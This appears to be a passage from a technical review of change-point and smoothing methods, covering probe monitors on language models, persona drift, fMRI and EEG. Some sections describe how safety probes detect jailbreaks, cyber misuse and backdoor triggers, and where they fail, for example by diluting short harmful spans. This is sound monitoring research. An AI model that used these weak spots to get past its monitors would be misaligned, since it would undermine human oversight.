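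Their method uses a CUSUM statistic, which compares the average score before and after each possible cut, with a factor that favours cuts with plenty of text on both sides. The method computes this statistic on many random stretches of the document, keeps the stretches where it exceeds a threshold, and cuts inside the shortest one, because a short stretch is less likely to contain two boundaries. A weighted version gives more influence to sentences with more reliable scores, usually the longer ones.

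They also prove that the method finds the right number of boundaries with high probability, including zero when there are none, if the human and machine scores differ enough and the segments are long enough. The squared difference between the average human and machine scores, multiplied by the length of the shortest segment, must exceed the noise variance times a constant and a logarithmic term. The proof assumes that each segment has a single author and therefore a constant expected score. A ramp violates that assumption, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

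The main experiment used 100 documents from each of three collections, with one true boundary per document. Error was measured with WindowDiff, which slides a window along the text and counts how often the true and estimated segmentations have different numbers of boundaries inside it, so a perfect score is zero. The last three columns show the average number of boundaries each method returned beyond the one true boundary.

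| Method | Error, WikiQA | Error, News | Error, Story | Surplus, WikiQA | Surplus, News | Surplus, Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted change points | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Unweighted change points | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Each sentence separately | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 12.5 |
| TextTiling (topic similarity) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

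Pooling neighbouring sentences clearly helps, and on the news articles it helps a great deal. The persistence prior is correct here because whoever wrote one sentence probably wrote the next.

In the TextTiling row, a surplus of −1 in every document means that the method never returned a boundary, yet its error was only about 0.3. The weighted method's error of 0.28 on the stories is therefore hardly better than making no cuts. The weighted method also returned an average of 3.6 boundaries per story. Each story had only one real step, so at least 72% of these boundaries were false.

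The team also tested documents that people wrote with a language model, where some sentences had mixed authorship. The change-point methods again had the lowest WindowDiff error, although a supervised model trained on that collection came closer to the right number of boundaries.

### Dating transitions in training

There is no ground truth for when a language model learns a rule of grammar. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small version of Meta's OPT model on 100 million words and saved copies during training, up to iteration 30,800. They tested the copies on 67 types of grammatical contrast, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. This gave a curve for each type showing how strongly the model preferred one kind of sentence over the other, and they looked for the point where the preference emerged.

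They dated the curves with a CUSUM and with a penalized segmentation from the software library ruptures, mainly using binary segmentation. For the nine types where the correct preference appeared late, the average date was iteration 20,367 with CUSUM and 6,994 with ruptures. For causative verbs, the dates were 30,000 and 8,200.

A gap that wide would be expected if the curves were gradual. Manna and colleagues' CUSUM subtracts the average before a cut from the average after it, without the factor that Li and colleagues use to favour balanced cuts. On a straight ramp, this difference is H/2 wherever the cut falls, so noise alone determines the date. Noise has the most influence near the ends, where one of the averages is taken over few readings. In the 44 types where the model ended up with the correct preference, many of the CUSUM dates are very early (350 or 1,250) or very late (28,000 or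 30,000), while the ruptures dates all lie between 3,450 and 9,750.

Manna and colleagues place the main structural organisation at around iteration 6,000. The ruptures dates may agree because the curves share a transition, but smooth curves could also produce an "early transition". A penalized method tends to cut a gradual curve near the middle of the list of readings, and the team saved copies more often early in training, so the middle of their list comes well before the middle of training. Fitting sloping segments to the same curves, or repeating the analysis with evenly spaced copies, would help to separate the two explanations.

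Their main finding does not depend on these dates, because it uses no change points. In 24 of the 67 types, the model preferred the ungrammatical sentences on average in both the first 30% and the last 30% of saved copies.

### Boundaries in a population of agents

In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) used PELT to segment two series from Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents post to each other. Kopteva sampled the feed 231 times in April and May 2026, usually about six hours apart, and turned each post into a vector that reflects its meaning. The first series, homogeneity, is the average similarity between posts in the same sample. The second, drift, is the distance between the average vectors of successive samples.

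Kopteva first removed a straight-line trend from each series, which eliminates a simple ramp but not a curve. Kopteva then used three penalties, the largest three times the smallest. As the penalty rose, the number of boundaries fell from 22 to 12 to 5 in homogeneity and from 17 to 5 to 3 in drift. A few large, well-separated steps would have given the same count at all three penalties. The ramp formula predicts that the number of segments would fall by a factor of only 1.4, but it is a rough guide here because Kopteva's misfit compares whole distributions. Most of the boundaries found at the lowest penalty evidently improved the fit by little more than that penalty.

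At the middle setting, homogeneity has 12 boundaries and drift has 5, and Kopteva concludes that the local behaviour of homogeneity changes more often. Autocorrelation could also explain the difference. When neighbouring readings have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a long average is about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent readings, so chance differences between segments are larger. Based on the decay times in the paper, ρ is about 0.57 for homogeneity and 0.30 for drift, which gives factors of 3.7 and 1.9. A penalty designed for independent noise is therefore further off for homogeneity than for drift. The extra boundaries in homogeneity may still be real, because real steps also raise the autocorrelation.

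Kopteva calls all of these boundaries candidates. Kopteva counts one as a transition in the population's collective state only if another measurement, such as the words the agents use, changes with it and there are several observations on each side. By that standard, the surviving dates are suggestive. The three for drift are 10 April, 8 May and 26 May, and each is within two days of one of the five for homogeneity. Three dates placed at random would all fall that close about 5% of the time. But both series come from the same vectors for the same posts, so a quirk in the sampling could make both change at once.

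The rule is good but easier to satisfy than it seems. Two unrelated random walks over the same two months would each tend to show a break near the middle, so their breaks would seem to match. Two measurements of one slow drift would match even more reliably. The second measurement is more convincing if it comes from different data, if it stays roughly level on both sides of the boundary, and if the match is closer than in surrogate series that drift in the same way but contain no steps.

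## What averaging does to probe scores over time

Averaging probe scores over a sliding window can create apparent persistence, even though it doesn't cut the series at definite times as change-point methods do. Neighbouring windows overlap, so their averages tend to be similar even when the scores are pure noise. If an analyst then marks segments where the averaged score is high, the length of those segments depends partly on the length of the window.

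A probe on a language model typically gives one score per token, and many teams average these scores before using them. A moving average of width W replaces each score with the mean of the last W scores. An exponential average keeps a single running value and updates it at every token:

new average = α × current score + (1 − α) × old average

A small α gives a long memory. With α = 0.1, the weight of a past score halves in about seven tokens.

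### How long noise stays on one side

Suppose the scores are normally distributed around zero and neighbouring scores have correlation ρ. Two neighbours then have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. (Two correlated normal variables behave like two directions separated by the angle arccos(ρ), and the chance that their signs differ is that angle as a share of a half-turn.) A run is an unbroken stretch on one side of zero. It ends when the sign changes, so its average length is one divided by that probability:

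mean run = π/arccos(ρ)

For independent noise, the correlation ρ between neighbouring scores is 0, and the mean run on one side of the median is 2 tokens. If the analyst averages the same noise over 16 tokens, neighbouring averages share 15 of their 16 scores, so ρ rises to 15/16 and the mean run to 8.8 tokens. For an exponential average of independent noise that gives the newest score weight α, ρ is 1 − α.

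| Smoothing | Noise variance left | Mean run in pure noise (tokens) | Tokens to register half of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.0 | 1 |
| Exponential, α = 0.5 | 33% | 3.0 | 1 |
| Exponential, α = 0.1 | 5% | 7.0 | 7 |
| 4-token window | 25% | 4.3 | 2 |
| 16-token window | 6% | 8.8 | 8 |
| 64-token window | 2% | 17.7 | 32 |

For wide windows, the mean run length is about 2.2 times the square root of W, so a window four times as wide doubles it. With the 16-token window, 29% of runs last a single token because the average jitters as it crosses zero, and the rest last 12 tokens on average. An analyst who discards the one-token runs as noise will report even longer segments.

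Real probe scores are often correlated before anyone averages them. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.5 and fades geometrically with distance, a 16-token average lengthens the mean run from 3 tokens to about 15. If the correlation is 0.9, the mean run grows from 7 tokens to 31. A plot of smoothed scores is hard to interpret without knowing the correlation of the raw scores. These run lengths assume a threshold at the average score. Alarm thresholds are usually much higher, so the stretches above them are shorter and rarer.

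Averaging can also turn a single token into a segment. Suppose a probe gives one token a score of 20 and every other token a score of 0, and the threshold is 1. The 16-token average jumps to 1.25, stays there for 16 tokens, and drops back to 0. On a plot this looks like a brief state with sharp edges. An exponential average with α = 0.1 jumps to 2 and then decays, staying above the threshold for seven tokens.

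Isolated spikes like this are a practical problem. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses an exponential average with α = 0.1 to examine probes for harmful intent, and finds that many react to a few striking words. For example, most of the probes it tests flag a harmless discussion of game strategy. Averaging can spread the reaction to one such word over a whole clause.

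### Older warnings about slow signals

The economist Eugen Slutsky made a similar point in 1927 with digits from a Soviet government lottery. He added up every ten consecutive digits, and the moving sum rose and fell much like an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877. For a ten-term sum, the run-length formula gives runs of about seven steps above or below the average, so the moving sum has "cycles" of roughly 14 steps.

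Shinn (2023) described phantom oscillations in principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many recordings by the few patterns that account for most of their variance. When the recordings are smooth in time, the leading patterns can look like waves even if nothing in the data oscillates. In their commentary on this work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that such methods optimise specific statistics of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

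Independent random walks show how strong the effect can be. If each walk's own average is subtracted, the first principal component of a large collection is half a cosine wave and accounts for about 61% of the variance. The second is a full cosine wave and accounts for about 15%. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola, which an analyst could easily mistake for a path the whole population follows.

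Slow signals also seem to correlate with each other. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) examined the claim that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent the value of each action an animal can take. These values change slowly because the animal learns them from rewards over many trials. The researchers simulated 20,000 neurons that had no connection to any task. Each neuron's firing rate followed a random walk, starting at 2.5 spikes per second and typically changing by about 0.1 per trial. They then matched the neurons at random to simulated learning sessions and used a standard regression to find neurons whose spikes followed the value of exactly one of two actions.

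Slightly under 10% of the neurons should have passed by chance, but 42% did. The same test picked out 42% of simulated neurons that did represent an action value, so in these simulations, passing the test was no evidence that a neuron represented a value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied a method that avoids this problem to real recordings in which earlier work had identified action-value neurons, and detected no action-value representation. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) still maintain, in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, that the representation is robust.

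Averaging can also make unrelated probe scores look correlated. If two probes' scores over 500 tokens are independent noise, and each is smoothed with a 16-token moving average, the smoothed scores contain about as much information about their correlation as 47 independent tokens would. A test at the 5% level that still treats all 500 tokens as independent will find a significant correlation about 55% of the time.

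### What smoothing gains

Despite these problems, averaging often makes probes better detectors. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes at Anthropic to recognise prompts that seek information about biological weapons. They trained the probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, averaging the activations over each whole prompt. When they also averaged over the whole prompt at test time, the probe performed worse than the smallest language model they had trained as a classifier. They then took the same kind of probe, computed an exponential average of its token scores with α = 0.5, and used the highest value as the score for the prompt. This version performed between two classifiers that use roughly 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model.

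The whole-prompt average fails because harmful text can be a tiny part of a long prompt. If 20 harmful tokens in a 10,000-token prompt each score higher by some amount, the average rises by only 1/500 of that amount.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares several ways of combining token scores in probes that detect cyberattack requests. The long prompts in its tests average more than 900,000 tokens. The last column is a weighted error rate that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

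| Probe and score for the prompt | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest exponential average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 8.6% |
| Attention, highest 10-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 2.6% |
| Attention, highest single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 70.5% | 21.9% |

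The attention probes learn which tokens to weight more heavily, so the rows differ in more than the window. Still, the pattern roughly matches the effect of averaging on random noise. Among 900,000 independent, normally distributed scores, the highest is nearly 5 standard deviations above the mean by chance. An exponential average with α = 0.5 reduces this to about 2.8 of the original standard deviations, and a plain 10-token average reduces it to about 1.5. Harmful text that lasts ten tokens or more keeps its full score in the 10-token average, so it stands out more from the noise.

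In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) also averaged the probe's scores during training, over 16 tokens. In use, they switched to an exponential average because it requires storing only one number. They wanted to stop a single token with a spuriously high activation from flagging a whole exchange. They expected harmful content to give consistent evidence, which is a persistence prior about harmful text.

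The team tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get around a model's safeguards, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and both weaker and much stronger smoothing missed more attacks. The best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It was also trained with a loss that gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, and removing either this weighting or the averaging made the results worse.

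*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) found less need for averaging. The team compared six probe designs with and without a 4-token average, and four of the six did best on validation data without it. One of those four scores each token separately and has no memory of its own. The team tried no window longer than four tokens, so this does not contradict the earlier result for 16 tokens.

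The labels may explain part of the difference. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had one label for each exchange, so the training data did not show which tokens were harmful, and averaging partly made up for that. Alfano and colleagues labelled chunks, each containing a single request, action or explanation.

The best window length also depends on how long the target lasts. Two of the seven probes that Alfano and colleagues list for comparison have no mechanism for carrying information from token to token. One is meant to detect invented names and other hallucinated entities, and the other signs of misaligned reasoning. A made-up name may last only a few tokens, so a 16-token average would mix its scores with those of the text before it.

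### What smoothing costs in delay

A moving average takes time to rise, but it also reduces noise, so a team can use a lower threshold. Suppose the noise in the raw scores has a standard deviation of 1, and the team keeps false alarms rare by setting the threshold four standard deviations above the normal level. The threshold is then 4 above normal without smoothing, 1 with a 16-token window and 0.5 with a 64-token window.

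If we ignore the remaining noise, text that raises the score by 4 triggers the unsmoothed alarm at its first token. The 16-token average takes 4 tokens to reach its threshold, and the 64-token average takes 8. Text that raises the score by only 1 never triggers the unsmoothed alarm, but it triggers the 16-token alarm after 16 tokens and the 64-token alarm after 32. Each average misses passages shorter than its delay. The 64-token average is worth its extra delay only for text that raises the score by between 0.5 and 1, which the 16-token average misses however long the text continues.

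*SpecGuard* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a detector of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger activates. The detector scores each query rather than each token. Averaging the scores of W queries divides the variance of the noise by W, which helps if an attacker uses the trigger repeatedly. But if only one query in the window contains the trigger, its effect on the average shrinks by a factor of W, while the standard deviation of the noise shrinks only by a factor of √W. With a window of 25 queries, the signal-to-noise ratio for that query is one fifth of what it would be without averaging.

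Alarms can also be late for reasons other than smoothing. Alfano and colleagues ran their main probe, which uses no smoothing, on 2,828 conversations that contained harmful chunks. The first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 56% of conversations, later in 28%, and earlier in 10%. The probe raised no alarm in the remaining 6%.

### Why a useful alarm need not mark an internal state

These probes have to match labels on text, and harmful text often runs for many tokens. Working malware, for example, usually takes many lines, so the token after a harmful one is probably harmful too, and it is reasonable to build that assumption into a detector. But as in the earlier example of the house fire, this persistence is a property of the document, so the averaged alarm would work just as well if the network held no "harmful" state.

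A probe can be good at recognising harmful conversations but bad at locating the harm within them. Alfano and colleagues trained matched pairs of probes, one with a label for each chunk and one with a single label for the whole conversation, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one pair, the probe with conversation labels was slightly better at picking out harmful conversations (0.958 against 0.947) but much worse at picking out the harmful requests within them (0.641 against 0.900). The timing of rises and falls in that probe's score is therefore weak evidence about when anything changed inside the network.

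The persistence can also come from the probe. Alfano and colleagues' main probe is a small recurrent network that carries 128 numbers from token to token, updating them along the way. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in conversations that also contained harm, but only 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless conversations. The probe's memory could be keeping its scores high after a harmful chunk has passed. The language model's own use of earlier text could also be responsible. Some harmful chunks may also have been labeled harmless, since the team inspected the flagged chunks and found that many did seem harmful. Running a probe without memory on the same chunks would help separate the effect of the probe's memory from the other two explanations.

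Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also tried a loss based on the highest score so far. That maximum can never fall, so if an analyst plots it, every conversation that crosses the threshold will show exactly one switch, from safe to harmful, even if its later scores are low.

### When a direction changes its meaning

Tracking a probe's score through a conversation involves a second persistence assumption, that the score measures the same property at the end as at the start. A linear probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and researchers usually find that direction using short prompts. What the direction represents could change as the conversation continues.

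Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemma 3 27B model in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They gave the model yes/no questions with an answer already filled in, took the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", and trained a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one. They call the sum of these differences the margin. It is negative when the probe mostly scores false answers higher.

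They began with a short exchange in which the user announces an "opposite day" and the model's replies are deliberately wrong. The margin turned negative, which suggested that the probe had picked up something closer to the expected answer than to the truth. So they retrained the probe on both normal and opposite-day prompts, to make it separate true answers from false ones in both settings.

The new probe also failed in longer conversations. The team replayed two scripts that other models had helped produce. One is about whether the model is conscious, and in the other the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but turned negative for questions about the topic of each conversation. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation about consciousness.

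The same question now followed a different conversation, so in one sense the text changed. The network's processing changed too, and this affected its answers. Its accuracy fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions and from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The direction did not reverse across all topics, because the margin on general facts stayed stable. More plausibly, the direction follows what counts as a correct answer in the role the model is playing. If so, "factual" is the wrong name for it on topics where the role departs from the truth.

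Other experiments support this explanation. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. Averaging over several turns would cancel out these swings. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin much of the way back. Science-fiction stories that the model presented as fiction had much less effect than conversations in which it played a part. These results look more like a network responding to its current role than a belief slowly building up.

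The team also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. They used a related direction, taken from the token before the answer, that normally pushes the model towards "Yes". After the long conversation about chakras it pushed the model towards "No" instead, but after the one about consciousness it still worked roughly as expected. The evidence covers only a few conversations, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed little change in its margins.

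### Drift along the assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies persona drift, in which a model slips out of its usual role as a helpful assistant. The researchers asked three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. The assistant axis is the direction from the average of these characters to the model's default assistant.

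The team then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. During coding and writing help, the three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved well away from it. The published curves average over the tokens in each reply and then over conversations, so they would look smooth even if scores in individual conversations changed abruptly between turns.

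To find out what drives the movement, Lu and colleagues embedded 15,000 user messages as vectors that reflect their meaning, then used these vectors to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

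A model with no lasting persona state could produce both results. Suppose each reply's position depends only on the latest message plus independent noise, and the message explains 65% of the variance in position. The message would then explain 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply if the relevant property of the user's messages had a correlation of about 0.56 from one turn to the next. That seems plausible for people who stay on one subject. If each message instead shifted the model a little from its previous position, the messages should predict the changes much better.

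The regression does not show that the latest message causes the position. A message about grief is also a sign that the whole conversation is therapy-like. If the first few turns set the position and the model held it, later messages would still predict the position well but changes in it poorly. A user's message also depends on the model's previous reply, as Lu and colleagues note. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the final message fixed and changing the conversation before it.

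There is better evidence that the axis keeps its meaning. Limiting how far activations could move away from the assistant end reduced harmful responses to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. The axis therefore affects behaviour in the expected direction, at least for those prompts. However, it does not measure harmfulness itself, because the angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gives harmful answers more often.

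In another experiment, the team assigned the model a character, asked it a harmless question, and then asked a harmful one in the next turn. The position of the first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn. This could reflect a persona that lasts from one turn to the next, or the instruction to play the character, which was still in the text when the model gave its second answer.

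## Comparing segments with surrogate data that have no discrete states

Surrogate data are artificial series that keep some statistics of a real recording but have no discrete states. An analyst can check segments from any method by measuring how often the same method finds equally clean segments in surrogate data. How much this check proves depends on which statistics the surrogates keep. Comparison with the simplest surrogate, the same readings in random order, cannot distinguish lasting states from slow drift.

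### How the comparison works

The analyst chooses a statistic, such as the mean segment length, and computes it for the real recording and for many surrogate series. If 9 of 999 surrogates have a value at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. The analyst can then reject the null hypothesis that the recording came from the same kind of process as the surrogates. But that hypothesis usually combines several assumptions, and rejecting it does not show which of them is wrong.

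Each surrogate has to go through the whole analysis, including any smoothing. Suppose a team smooths independent noise with a 16-token average, which produces runs averaging 8.8 tokens. If the team shuffles the smoothed scores, the surrogates' runs average only 2 tokens, so the noise appears persistent by comparison. If it shuffles the raw scores and then smooths them, the surrogates' runs also average 8.8 tokens, and the noise no longer appears persistent.

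### Four kinds of surrogate

Shuffling puts the readings in random order. In a recording with many channels, the analyst keeps all the readings from one moment together, which preserves the correlations between channels at that moment.

An autoregressive (AR) model treats each reading as a weighted sum of the previous few readings plus random noise. The analyst estimates the weights from the recording, then generates new series with fresh noise. With many channels, the sum for each channel can also include past readings from the others.

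Phase randomisation uses the Fourier transform to express a series as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, an amplitude and a phase (the point in its cycle at which it starts). The analyst keeps the amplitudes, draws random phases and adds the waves up again. This preserves the autocorrelation at every lag, which depends only on the amplitudes. Shifting the phases by the same random amounts in every channel also preserves the correlations between channels. But a sum of many waves with random phases is close to normally distributed, so a distribution with two peaks becomes one with a single peak.

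The most demanding option is to fit a complete rival model with no discrete states and simulate data from it. One such model is a linear dynamical system, in which a hidden continuous variable follows one linear rule plus noise, and the readings are noisy functions of that variable. The analyst can add the stimulus or the subject's head movements as inputs, and can replace the normal distribution of the readings with one suited to spike counts.

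| Surrogate | What it keeps | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | The values of the readings | The order of the readings matters |
| Simulated AR series | Correlations at the lags in the model | The process is nonlinear, non-Gaussian or non-stationary, or the model has too few lags |
| Phase-randomised series | Correlations at every lag | The process is nonlinear, non-Gaussian or non-stationary |
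| Fitted model with a continuous latent variable | Whatever the model captures, including any inputs | That particular model is not enough |

A process is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. The ranking is approximate, because a poorly fitted latent-variable model can match the autocorrelation less well than phase randomisation. Even a well-chosen continuous model can fail to match the data because the real process is continuous in some other way.

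### Two series with the same autocorrelation

A system that switches between −1 and +1, keeping its value at each step with probability p = 0.975, holds each value for 40 steps on average. The product of two neighbouring values is +1 when the system stays and −1 when it switches, so the correlation between neighbours is p − (1 − p) = 0.95. Each further step multiplies the correlation by the same factor, so at a distance of k steps it is 0.95ᵏ.

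An autoregressive series in which each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus normally distributed noise also has a correlation of 0.95ᵏ between values k steps apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.31, the series has a variance of 1, like the two-state system. The two series then have the same mean, variance, autocorrelation and power spectrum (the strength of each frequency), but the autoregressive series has no states and drifts through every level between its extremes.

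A shuffle control appears to confirm persistence in both series. In a shuffled series of 1,000 readings, the correlation between neighbouring readings is usually within 0.06 of zero, far below 0.95. The next table gives the mean length of a run on one side of zero.

| Series | As recorded | After shuffling | After phase randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state, p = 0.975 | 40 | 2 | 9.9 |
| Autoregressive, coefficient 0.95 | 9.9 | 2 | 9.9 |

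Phase randomisation does separate the two series, because it turns the two-state series into something very like the autoregressive one, with much shorter runs than the original. But it works only with a suitable statistic, such as run length. Autocorrelation would show no difference for either series, because the surrogates match it by design.

The gap in run length also depends on clean measurements. With measurement noise of standard deviation 1, the mean run in the two-state series drops to 3.6 steps, compared with 2.9 after phase randomisation. Fitting an HMM can recover the long stays, but it also lengthens the runs in the autoregressive series. Suppose the HMM has p = 0.975, levels of ±0.8 and a variance of 0.36 within each state, roughly what results from cutting the autoregressive series at zero. The best path then stays in the same state during an excursion across zero unless the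 readings in that excursion add up to more than about 1.7. Five readings that average 0.3 add up to only 1.5, so the HMM joins the runs on either side.

The two-state series is also stationary if it starts in either state with equal probability, because it then has a one-half chance of being at +1 at every step. *Interpreting Temporal Fluctuations in Resting-State Functional Connectivity MRI* (Liégeois, Laumann and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that a stationary process can have brain states. Stationarity is a property of all the recordings a process could produce, whereas researchers compute their statistics from the recordings they have. A test for non-stationarity can therefore miss real states.

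### Evidence that levels are discrete

The most direct way to compare the two series is with histograms of their readings. The noise-free two-state series takes only two values, while the autoregressive series has a histogram with a single broad peak. If a two-state series spends equal time in each state and has normal noise, its histogram has two peaks only when the levels are more than two noise standard deviations apart, so a single peak does not rule out discrete states.

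Two peaks can also appear by chance. When neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.95, 1,000 readings estimate the average about as precisely as 26 independent ones, and a histogram of 26 readings is often lumpy. The analyst should therefore compare the dip between the peaks with the dips in autoregressive or phase-randomised surrogates, which vary just as slowly but come from a process whose distribution has a single peak.

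Another test is held-out prediction, in which the analyst fits a discrete model and a continuous one to part of the recording, then compares how well they predict the rest. The held-out part should consist of long stretches, because either model can easily predict a single missing reading from its neighbours.

Squared error one step ahead cannot distinguish the two series. In both, the best guess for the next value is 0.95 times the current one, and the mean squared error of that guess is 0.0975. But the errors are distributed differently. In the two-state series, the guess is off by 0.05 on 97.5% of steps and by 1.95 on the others. In the autoregressive series, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.31. A score based on the probability that each model assigned to the actual reading can detect this difference.

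### Changing connectivity in fMRI

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the BOLD signal, which follows changes in blood oxygen and so tracks neural activity slowly and indirectly. Functional connectivity is the correlation between the signals of two brain regions. Researchers studying dynamic functional connectivity often scan a person at rest, compute this correlation in a sliding window, and group similar windows into brain states.

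Short windows give very noisy correlations. Suppose the true correlation between two regions is always 0.3 and the scanner takes an image every 2 seconds, so a one-minute window holds 30 images. If the images were independent, 95% of windows would give a correlation between −0.07 and 0.60. But the images are not independent, because the BOLD signal changes slowly. If 30 images carry as much information as 15 independent ones, the range widens to between −0.25 and 0.70. Because the windows overlap, the estimate moves gradually within this range, and a clustering method could divide the scan into periods of "weak" and "strong" connectivity.

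Laumann, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *On the Stability of BOLD fMRI Correlations*, used simulations and several sets of recordings to estimate how much of the observed change came from such sampling variability. They confirmed that tasks can alter the correlations, so fMRI can detect some real changes. During rest, however, sampling variability explained most of the apparent dynamics. Head motion explained the largest part of the remainder, and changes in sleep state also contributed. They conclude that one correlation structure may adequately describe the resting brain as fMRI measures it.

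Their result still allows for real and lasting changes in the scanner, such as falling asleep, but it counts against the more ambitious reading that each segment reflects a new train of thought.

Liégeois and colleagues found that a common way to make autoregressive surrogates, which simulates two brain regions at a time, is more prone to false positives than phase randomisation or an autoregressive method that simulates all regions together. They then applied the other two methods to scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection. For most participants, they could not reject the null hypothesis of a stationary, linear and Gaussian process.

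Liégeois and colleagues do not take this as proof that connectivity is static. In an autoregressive model, activity in one region can influence another region a moment later, which an ordinary correlation between simultaneous signals leaves out. Autoregressive models explained the fluctuations in connectivity significantly better than static models did. They also did better than a popular model with discrete states, and the team regards this as a sign that resting fMRI has no discrete states.

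That last inference is weaker than the others because a basic HMM ignores correlation over time within a state, so it could perform worse on smooth BOLD signals whether or not the brain has discrete states. A fairer comparison would give both models the same autoregressive rule and let only one switch between several patterns of noise correlation. If switching still did not improve performance on held-out scans, the case against discrete states would be much stronger.

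The list of possible causes has changed little since. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton (2024), in *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity*, name sampling error, physiological artifacts, arousal and task state as contributors to the variability. *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface* (2026), a clinical review of brain imaging in cognitive disorders around the time of surgery, also warns that dynamic analyses can create apparently meaningful states from noise, motion or arousal. It calls strong null models and test–retest reliability essential.

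Dwell times can be reliable even when there are no discrete states, so a reliability test still needs the null model. Suppose two people have no discrete states, but the correlation between neighbouring readings is always 0.95 in one person's signal and 0.90 in the other's. The run-length formula gives mean runs of 9.9 and 7.0 steps, so their "dwell times" would differ in every session.

### Microstates in EEG

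Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp many times faster than fMRI takes images. Researchers group the patterns of voltage across the electrodes into a few typical maps and label each moment with the map it most resembles. They call the resulting segments microstates. In *EEG microstate syntax analysis*, Haydock, Kadir and colleagues (2025) describe microstates as "quasi-stable" periods and recommend comparing microstate sequences with the continuous signal.

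A common way of labelling microstates adds its own persistence prior. It assigns maps only when the field across the scalp peaks in strength, then extends each label until the field weakens between two peaks. If there are 20 peaks per second, microstates shorter than 50 milliseconds become very unlikely, whatever the brain is doing.

*EEG microstates as a continuous phenomenon* (Mishra, Englitz and Cohen, 2020) argues for a continuous view. This labelling overlooks the activity between the peaks, which contains information about how the field changes. If the field passes gradually from one map to another, a microstate boundary marks only the point where the nearest map changes.

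Other studies have tested the sequence of labels against a simple null model that, unlike the usual surrogates, has discrete states. A sequence is Markov of order 0 if the next label doesn't depend on earlier ones, of order 1 if it depends only on the current label, and of order 2 if it depends only on the current label and the one before it. Von Wegner, Tagliazucchi and Laufs (2017), in *Information-theoretical analysis of resting state EEG microstate sequences*, found that none of their recordings satisfied any of the three. *Frequency Analysis of EEG Microstate Sequences in Wakefulness and NREM Sleep* (2023) applies these tests to wakefulness and three stages of sleep, and rejects orders 0 and 1 for every subject in all four conditions. In the deepest stage of sleep, 10 of 19 sequences were compatible with order 2.

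A continuous signal would fail these tests. Suppose the field rotates steadily through four maps and spends 15 samples near each. The chance of leaving a map then depends on how long the field has been near it, which cannot be determined from the last one or two labels. A system with discrete states and a fixed minimum stay in each would also fail, for the same reason. The results are therefore evidence against simple Markov switching, including the geometric durations of an ordinary HMM, but they do not show whether the states are discrete.

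The transition probabilities also seemed to change during many recordings. Von Wegner and colleagues detected such changes in 80% of subjects with 10-second windows, 60% with 20-second windows and 44% with 40-second windows. This could mean that the changes are brief, or it could reflect the test, which compares transition matrices and may count other dependence between labels as a change in the probabilities. They also found that the sequences have finite memory over long periods, which places their structure between a memoryless Markov chain and a process with long-range correlation.

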